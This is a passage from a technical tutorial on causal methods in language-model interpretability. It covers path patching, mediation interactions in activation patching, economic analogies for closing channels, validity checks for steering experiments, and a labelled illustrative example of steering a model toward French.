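2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the new prompt and hold every other head at its original output. Save the input that now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt a last time and change only the receiver's input, to the value saved in step 2. Everything after the receiver responds normally.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered run.

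Step 2 isolates the route, and step 3 shows how it affects the answer. To measure the sender's direct effect on the output, the researcher chooses the final residual stream as the receiver.

This procedure holds only attention heads, so influence that passes through feed-forward parts still counts as direct. *Observable Propagation* (2023) describes a stricter version for a single connection. Since the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can swap one term of the receiver's input:

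$$x' = x_{\text{original}} - o_{\text{original}} + o_{\text{new}}$$

where $o$ is the sender's output. If one coordinate of the input is 10, of which the sender supplied 2, and the sender would supply 5 on the new prompt, the receiver gets 13. No other component has a chance to react. Two studies could therefore report different direct effects for the same pair of heads, and both be right.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a path patch by its senders, its receivers and the variables that the researcher freezes. If no variables are frozen, the receivers also get the changes that the senders cause in intermediate variables. A path patching result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which variables were frozen.

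To test longer routes, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) copies a component once for each route that uses its output. Suppose a head feeds a later layer both directly and through another head. One copy can then process the new prompt while the other processes the original. This measures what Judea Pearl called a path-specific effect. But the number of routes grows quickly with depth (816 in the earlier example of a token three places later and 16 layers), so nobody tests them all. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with whole residual-stream vectors and using path patching last, to test how the few components that matter interact.

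### Closing routes along the text

The same idea works from one token to the next. Suppose the researcher injects a pulse at position $t$ and measures the outcome $k$ tokens later. A second run on the same tokens, without the injection, supplies the values to hold. The routes below follow from how attention works:

| What the researcher holds at its untouched value | Route this closes |
|---|---|
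| The sampled tokens | The words that the model writes |
| Keys and values at position $t$ | Later tokens drawing on the altered position |
| Keys and values at the tokens in between | Relay |
| Attention weights | Changes in how much each token contributes |
| Value vectors | Changes in what each token contributes |

Holding the first two rows closes every route from a pulse to later tokens, so if any effect remains at a later position, the code has an error. Holding only the second row lets the injection act solely through the choice of the next token. A simple way to do this is to let the model pick that token with the injection, then overwrite the stored keys and values at position $t$ with the untouched ones and continue.

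To block relay to an outcome at position $t+k$, the researcher uses the stored keys and values from the injected run at $t$ and from the untouched run at the tokens in between. The model then processes only the token at $t+k$, so each value of $k$ needs a separate one-token calculation. This tests relay by intervention, unlike Xiang's division of the response into direct and relayed shares.

Holding the sampled tokens takes four runs. The researcher has the model write one text with the injection and one without, then feeds each text to the model with and without the injection. If $Y(i, w)$ is the outcome with injection $i$ and text $w$, there are two ways to measure what the words contribute:

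$$Y(0,1) - Y(0,0) \qquad \text{or} \qquad Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

Both change only the text, but they can give different answers.

### Why the parts may not add up

Let $X$ be the injection and $M$ a mediator, such as the French words the model writes because of the injection. Suppose the outcome is $X + M + XM$, and $M$ normally equals $X$.

| $X$ | $M$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
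| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

Moving $X$ from 0 to 1 also moves $M$ from 0 to 1 and changes the outcome by 3. The direct and indirect parts each give 1 on their own. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction $XM$, which is nonzero only when $X$ and $M$ are both 1.

The mediator's importance now depends on which run the researcher starts from. Restoring $M$ in the untreated run raises the outcome from 0 to 1. Removing $M$ from the treated run lowers it from 3 to 1, a change of 2, because the interaction disappears along with $M$'s own contribution.

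Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions of activation patching disagree for this reason. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run measures the indirect effect alone. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run measures the indirect effect plus the interaction, which is

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{removed}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

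In the example, the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The total effect is always the sum of the direct effect, the indirect effect and the interaction. The "natural indirect effect" is 1 under Pearl's definition and 2 under the one that Vaidvanathan and colleagues use, so it is safer to say which run the experiment started from.

The interaction is negative when other components can produce the mediator's effect without it. In the earlier example, restoring a position recovered 3 of the 6 lost points, but corrupting it lowered the score by only 1, so the interaction is −2. The pattern is more extreme for one head in GPT-2 Small. Restoring it raises the correct name's lead by 2.575, the most of any head, but the interaction is −2.281, so corrupting it in the clean run lowers the lead by only 0.294. It ranks twelfth by that measure.

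Other heads matter only when the rest of the circuit is working. Nine heads that help the model detect a repeated name had almost no effect when Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored them one at a time in a prompt with no repeated name. When they corrupted these heads in the clean run, all nine ranked among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads by effect. A search that patches in only one direction will miss one kind of head or the other.

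The disagreement depends on how different the two prompts are. When they differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain this with the formula

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$$

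Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the mediator's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ measures how nonlinear the outcome's response is. The interaction is small if either change is small.

This is a good reason to study routes with weak injections first. If $X$ in the example rises only to 0.1, the total effect is 0.21 and the interaction is 0.01, or 5% of the total instead of 33%, so the parts nearly add up. But a share measured with weak injections may not hold at strengths that visibly change the text, so the researcher has to repeat the measurement at those strengths.

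Adding up the effects of many components is riskier still. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known name circuit lowered the right name's lead by about 4.8, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The remaining 118 heads have no single share of the total effect, because they add 1.4 to the lead when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.1 when it is corrupted.

### How a refusal vector travels

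Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, blocked several of the routes by which a vector controls whether a model refuses a request. They used three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and injected the vector at every token, either to make the models refuse harmless requests or to make them comply with harmful ones. To freeze the attention weights, they ran the model twice at each generation step, first without the injection to get the weights, then with the injection and those saved weights to determine the next token.

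| What they held or removed | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes in attention weights | 9% |
| All changes in value vectors | 64% |
| The vector's direct effect on value vectors | 47% |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward parts | 45% |

Most of the effect therefore travelled through the information that attention carries, rather than through changes in the attention weights. Freezing those weights reduced the effect by between 3% and 15% in every combination of model and request type, so this finding is fairly consistent. The figure for the feed-forward parts varied much more, from 23% to 76%.

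The losses in the table add up to more than 100%, partly because the routes overlap. For example, a change in a feed-forward part can alter the value vectors in later layers. But the losses could exceed 100% even without overlap, because attention multiplies weights by values, much like the $XM$ term in the example. Suppose an injection raises a token's attention weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and its value from 1 to 2, so its contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Holding the weight at 0.2 loses half of that rise and holding the value at 1 loses three quarters, for a total of 125%.

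The 9% also leaves out part of attention's effect. At each step, both runs processed the text the steered model had written so far, so attention could still shift in response to the new words. Cheng and colleagues froze only the shifts that the altered activations caused on a given text. They also tested just one concept, at one layer in each model. The effect of a vector for an instruction such as "answer from the first paragraph" might depend much more on which tokens the model attends to.

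### How economists close a channel

Nearly all American recessions between the Second World War and the 1990s followed a rise in oil prices. The central bank usually raised interest rates around the same time, so either could have caused the downturns. Bernanke, Gertler and Watson (1997), in *Systematic Monetary Policy and the Effects of Oil Price Shocks*, tried to separate the two effects with a vector autoregression (VAR). They adapted a method from Sims and Zha (2006), in *Does Monetary Policy Generate Recessions?*, which had circulated as a draft since 1995. After the oil shock, the economist adds a policy shock every month, just large enough to keep the interest rate where it would have been without the oil shock.

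Suppose a rise in oil prices directly lowers output by 0.3% and also leads the central bank to raise its interest rate by 0.5 points. If each point lowers output by 0.8%, output falls by 0.7% in total. A policy shock of −0.5 points cancels the rate increase and leaves a fall of 0.3%, so the bank's reaction accounts for the other 0.4%. Using actual data, Bernanke and colleagues attributed two thirds to three quarters of the fall in output to the central bank's reaction, and an even larger share in another version of the simulation.

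In a comment published with the paper, Christopher Sims objected that a fixed interest rate was too dramatic a change of policy. It would have led to explosive inflation, so the public would have expected it to end. Hamilton and Herrera (2000), in *Oil Shocks and Aggregate Macroeconomic Behavior*, worked out the policy shocks that the calculation needed. The central bank would have had to set the rate lower than the public expected for 36 months in a row. If surprises are as often positive as negative, the chance of that is on the order of 1 in 100 billion. For the oil shock of 1973–74, the rate would have been as much as 9 percentage points below its actual level. The added policy shocks would have raised output by about 5% after four years, while a typical series of policy surprises rarely moves it by more than 2%.

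Hamilton and Herrera also found that the result depended on the VAR's seven monthly lags. With longer lags, even this policy would not have prevented a downturn. Researchers who study a language model avoid this second problem because they rerun the model itself instead of an estimate of it.

The result also depends on how much of the channel the economist closes. In 2011, Lutz Kilian and Logan Lewis removed only the central bank's direct response to the oil price and let the bank keep reacting to inflation and output. They found a much smaller role for monetary policy. In a language model, Bernanke and colleagues' method corresponds to holding a whole component fixed, and Kilian and Lewis's to cutting one connection into it.

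Dufour and Wang (2025), in *Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses*, measure a mediator's contribution without imposing a new policy. They multiply how far the shock moves the mediator by how strongly the mediator's movements affect the outcome, and add up these products over time. For news about oil supply, the interest rate contributed little because the shock moved it too little and too briefly. Consumer prices contributed much more. A route can be active even when the total effect is zero. In one of their examples, a shock moves the mediator by 0.4, which moves the outcome by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and a direct effect of −0.08 cancels this.

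The closest match to path patching is in *Transmission Channel Analysis in Dynamic Models* (Wegner, Lieb and colleagues, 2024). They represent the economy as a network, multiply the coefficients along each path from the shock to the outcome, and call any chosen set of paths a channel. If the channels share no path and together include every path, their effects add up exactly to the impulse response. A path that runs through both consumption and investment can belong to either channel, but including it in both would count its effect twice.

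Their method shows that two well-known measures of monetary policy shocks work through different channels, so they can't be measuring the same shock. The same comparison would be useful for two vectors that represent one concept and have similar total effects.

These economic decompositions add up because the models are linear and have no $XM$ term. Wegner and colleagues have to choose an order for variables that all adjust at once, and the links between those variables are predictive rather than causal. A transformer's architecture fixes the order, and the experimenter can test each link by changing it. But when a transformer's routes interact, the total effect can't be divided exactly among them.

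### Whether holding activations meets the same objection

The feasibility part of the objection doesn't apply, because software can set an activation to any value, whereas a central bank may be unable to keep interest rates 9 points lower. The Lucas critique also has little force for a model with fixed weights.

The objection that the shocks are implausible still applies, in a different form. Holding an activation at its untouched value amounts to a second injection, equal to that value minus the one the model would otherwise have computed. If the first injection pushes many later activations toward French, the corrections all push them back, like 36 rate cuts in a row. The model then processes a combination, such as altered value vectors with unaltered attention weights, that may never occur in ordinary text. Part of the measured loss could come from that mismatch rather than from closing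 the route.

Hamilton and Herrera's check also applies to corrections. The researcher can record each correction and compare it with how much that activation ordinarily varies along the same direction. As with repeated injections, the comparison has to cover the whole series. If 36 corrections of half a standard deviation all push the same way, their average is also half a standard deviation. That is three times the spread expected for the average of 36 independent ordinary variations, which is 1/6 of a standard deviation.

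Weaker injections need smaller corrections. Cutting a single connection should also disturb the model less than freezing a whole component, because the other components still receive what they would have received without the cut. If freezing the component removes much more of the effect than cutting the connection does, the difference may come from the component's other inputs, from interactions or from the unnatural state, and further path patches are needed to determine which.

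## Checking and reporting the result

A response that lasts for fifty tokens may still come from a bug, general disruption or a lucky choice of site. Someone judging the claim can go through eight checks, starting with those that take the least work. The list combines published controls with others that follow from how transformers work.

### Ruling out bugs and general disruption

The researcher can first check the positions before the injection. Their activations should be the same with and without it, apart from tiny rounding differences, which the researcher can recognize by running the unaltered model twice. Any other difference is a bug. The code may have added the vector at every position, or padding may have shifted the position numbers.

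The second check replaces the vector with random directions of the same length. A vector no better than random would beat all 99 of 99 random ones only 1% of the time. This check also shows how much of an effect is specific to the vector. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), subtracting the vector for a mathematical concept lowered a judge's score for that concept by 0.18. Subtracting random directions lowered it by 0.11, so about 60% of the drop was not specific to that vector.

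Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, so it is worth also comparing against vectors built for other purposes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) injected vectors meant to make two models carry out a particular word task. In Llama, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors of equal length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.544, above a random direction at 0.175 but below three structured comparison vectors at 0.612 to 0.665, so the effect wasn't specific to the task.

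A third check is to move the same vector to a placebo position, where the concept should matter less. If the response is just as large there, the claim about the position fails, though the claim about the vector may still hold. On the name task, replacing the activations at a supposed control token did about as much damage as replacing them at a name.

The fourth check is to reverse the vector's sign and see whether the effect reverses too. General disruption tends to push the outcome the same way whether the researcher adds or subtracts the vector, as Raj found with hallucination. But an effect can also fail to reverse because the outcome is already rare. If only 2% of the untouched texts contain French, subtracting the French vector can't lower that rate by more than 2 points, so the researcher should test the subtraction on French text.

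*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tests each concept vector against a rival concept. To pass, a Paris vector must raise the probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, a Tokyo vector must do the opposite, and random vectors must do neither. In each of five Qwen3 models, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed.

### Testing the concept and the readout

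The fifth check repeats the experiment with a second vector for the same concept, built from different texts because vectors from the same texts would share the same contamination. If the responses differ, the difference can show how much a correlate contributes. Suppose one French vector raises formality by 0.7 and the outcome by 24 points per unit of French, and another raises them by 0.2 and 14 points. The extra 0.5 units of formality account for the 10-point gap, so formality adds 20 points per unit and French alone adds 24 − 0.7 × 20 = 10 points. This assumes that the effects are additive and that the vectors don't differ in anything else that affects the outcome.

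Sixth, the effect has to be measured separately from the injected direction, because the injection changes the coordinate along that direction by definition. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) show how measuring along the injected direction can also hide a real difference. They studied how seven models represent the time scale of a plan or event, and moved activations from "short" toward "long" along a straight line and along a curve through the average activations for ten time scales, from one day to 500 years.

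In the main experiment, Gupta and Shenk ran the altered activation through the remaining layers and then applied a classifier at the last layer. In the control, they applied the injected layer's own classifier directly to the altered activation. The two paths differed by only about $10^{-7}$ in the control, which is rounding error, because a linear classifier measures only the part of an activation along its own axis and the two paths had the same endpoints.

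With the proper readout, the paths differed by up to 0.248 in measured unnaturalness in Gemma2-2B when the prompts implied the time scale without naming it. But in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and wording, the gap never exceeded 0.0005, so the paths really were much alike in most cases. The last-layer classifier had also learned from labels for "short" and "long", so a count of words in the generated text would be an even more independent check.

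Alternatively, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* has the unaltered model reread the finished text and measures the concept there, so the injection can affect the measurement only through the words. By this measure, injecting a concept's vector moved that concept in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model and 36 of 53 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Chance would give about 26. Someone still has to read the text, because at one high injection strength 94% of the words were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore".

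### New prompts and the cost of searching

The seventh check uses new kinds of prompt. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built a vector in Gemma-3-4B that was meant to favour correct answers. It did so when the model already considered the correct answer more probable, but it favoured the wrong answer when that was initially more probable. An average over both kinds of question could show a modest benefit and hide this reversal. The new prompts should therefore include cases where the unmodified model behaves differently, and the researcher should report results for those groups separately.

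Finally, the significance test must correct for the number of sites searched. Suppose a researcher tests 1,600 sites and none has any effect. At the usual 5% level, about 80 will look significant, and if the sites are independent, the largest estimate will on average be about 3.4 standard errors above zero. A simple correction divides the 5% by 1,600, which raises the threshold from 2 standard errors to about 4.2. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring sites give similar results.

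It is usually better to choose the site, layer and strength on one set of prompts and estimate the effect on another. In one representative model, Wu, Zhao and Chen found that a measure of how selectively single neurons respond to a concept fell from about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons to about 2 on new data. If the researcher tests only one site on the second set of prompts, that estimate needs no correction for the search.

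Splitting the data works less well when the researcher keeps going back to look for better candidates. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes measures of uncertainty that remain valid during such a search.

### Stating the assumptions

The checks don't settle what a result means, because that also depends on assumptions. Economists normally state the assumptions under which their data identify a causal effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They list three for activation patching:

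- Circuit completeness: the chosen components account for every causal pathway.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, which is what happens in the subspace illusion.
- Metric sufficiency: the score reflects the property that the claim is about.

A large patching effect supports none of these by itself.

Not every claim needs all three assumptions. Completeness is needed to claim that a circuit is the whole mechanism, but not to claim that patching one site changes the answer. An injection study needs a fourth assumption, that the vector contains the concept and nothing else that affects the outcome.

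Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, on what basis. They also want the paper to number its assumptions, give a test or possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Such sections could become boilerplate, so Lin and Liu ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones.

Lin and Liu's evidence that the field needs better disclosure of identification assumptions is limited. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, and only one person coded them. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. The coders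 also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in part. The audits therefore show a gap in some prominent papers, but not how common that gap is.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses some requests:

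| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations predict refusal | A classifier can detect refusal at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing activations changes refusal rates | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism for refusal, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
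| Counterfactual: what would have happened in one particular run | This change would have made the model refuse this request | The same change would work on other requests |

They place patching and steering at the second level. They argue that the third level requires a model of how the parts of the system depend on one another and of what stays fixed when one part changes.

Some counterfactual questions about a language model seem easy to answer. The network's equations determine how its activations depend on one another, so rerunning a text with one activation changed shows what the next-token probabilities would have been. Two kinds of counterfactual claim are harder to check. A claim about sampled text depends on an assumed sampling mechanism, and a claim such as "without the idea of French, the model would have written English" depends on whether the edit removed exactly that idea.

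Joshi and colleagues also had language models compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In the main analysis, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, often because of wording such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The exact share is unreliable, because when seven models repeated the classification with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%.

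### A complete report, with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example, including those in the heat map after it, are illustrative.

A researcher wants to know whether adding a French vector at one token of an English story makes the model write French, and for how long. The vector is the average activation on 200 French sentences minus the average on their English translations. The researcher scales it to two standard deviations of the ordinary variation along that direction. The prompt is the story's opening sentence, and the model has 32 layers. The researcher tries 24 sites on 100 stories, chooses the last token of the prompt at layer 14, and measures the effect on 300 other stories.

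For each story, the model writes ten continuations with the injection and ten without. The main outcome is whether a ten-token stretch contains a word from a French word list. The researcher also measures a fixed-text response on the continuations written without the injection. This is how much the injection changes the probability that the next token is French, averaged over each stretch.

| Tokens after the injection | Without | With | Free-generation response, in points | Fixed-text response, in points per token |
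|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2% | 31% | 29 (24 to 34) | 3.5 |
| 11–20 | 2% | 24% | 22 (17 to 27) | 0.4 |
| 41–50 | 2% | 15% | 13 (9 to 17) | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) |
| 91–100 | 3% | 9% | 6 (3 to 9) | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) |

The free-generation intervals reflect the variation between stories. Each is a 98.75% interval, so all four should simultaneously contain their true effects at least 95% of the time.

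An extra 3.5 points at each of ten tokens gives about a 30% chance of at least one French word, which accounts for the first row. From token 41 onward, the fixed-text response is at most about 0.1 points per token, or 1 point over ten tokens. That is far too little to explain a rise of 13 points, so by then the effect probably comes from the French words already written.

The table below shows the result of each check. All results except the one in the first row are changes in the share of continuations that contain French in tokens 1 to 10.

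| Check | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Positions before the injection | No response | No sign of a bug |
| 99 random directions of equal size | −1 to +3 | The vector beats all of them |
| Vectors for German and for formality | +2 and +3 | The effect is specific to French |
| Same vector at a word in mid-sentence | +9 | The last word matters more, but isn't the only one |
| Vector subtracted, on French stories | −24 | The effect reverses |
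| Second French vector, from news articles | +25 | The result doesn't depend on one set of texts |
| Person who doesn't know which texts are altered | +28 | The word list is adequate |
| Recipes instead of stories | +11 | The size doesn't carry over |
| The 100 stories used to choose the site | +36 | The search exaggerated the effect by 7 points |

The result supports this claim: "In this model, adding this French vector at layer 14 to the last token of an English story's opening sentence, at a size of two standard deviations, makes continuations more likely to contain a French word. The share with a French word rises by 29 percentage points in the first ten tokens (24 to 34) and by 6 points in tokens 91 to 100 (3 to 9)."

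It doesn't license "the model chooses its language at layer 14", because the researcher tested only what an added vector can do.

### Reading the same case from a heat map

For a patching experiment, the researcher needs two prompts that match token for token, such as "She said bonjour. Then she" and "She said hello. Then she". We assume that each word is one token. The researcher runs the "hello" prompt, patches in one activation at a time from the "bonjour" prompt, and measures how much of the difference in French against English scores returns at the last token:

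| Layer | said | bonjour | . | Then | she |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 60% |
| 14 | 0% | 55% | 12% | 6% | 15% |
| 4 | 0% | 97% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The experiment's design accounts for the zeros under "said", the high recovery at "bonjour" in the lowest layers, and the high recovery at the last token near the top. The informative results are in the layers between. By layer 20, most of the effect has moved from "bonjour" to the last token, and some of it may have passed through the full stop and "Then".

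Large patching effects in the upper layers are also weak evidence about a concept. When Gupta and Shenk patched the entire activation, the effect grew with depth in all seven models, as they expected, because fewer layers remained to weaken it. In Pythia-12B and Gemma2-2B, the share of this effect that a single time-scale direction reproduced fell steeply with depth. Other models showed weaker trends, and one showed the opposite trend, so the researcher has to measure this share for each model.

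Adding up the cells would be a mistake, because patching one site at a time can miss an interaction completely, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Suppose one component's output $a$ is normally 0, a later component's output $b$ copies it, and the answer depends on $a(b-a)$. This term stays at zero when only $a$ is patched, because $b$ then equals $a$, and when only $b$ is patched, because $a$ is still 0. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ together makes it 2.

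To test whether a later component's effect depends on an earlier one, the researcher changes the earlier component and measures the later one's effect again. For one pair of attention heads in GPT-2 Small's name task, Kadu and colleagues found that the median change was only 2.62% of the effect's typical size. A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, also met their limits. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads is unresolved, and other heads in the same task interact strongly.

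The best site on the heat map could differ from the best site in the report. Injecting the French vector at "bonjour" in layer 4 might do nothing, although patching there recovers 97%. The patch also carries over the word's spelling, which could explain the recovery, or the vector may not suit this text. The vector might also work at a site where patching recovers little. The injection could be acting through a route that ordinary text doesn't use, or later layers could be compensating for the patch.

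The two methods could also give different results for how long the effect lasts. The heat map measures the prediction of a single token, so a strong effect there might disappear two words later, while a weak one might last for a hundred tokens if a few French words keep it going. To compare the methods fairly, the researcher can apply the patch at the site from the report, let the model write freely, and count French words in the same four stretches.
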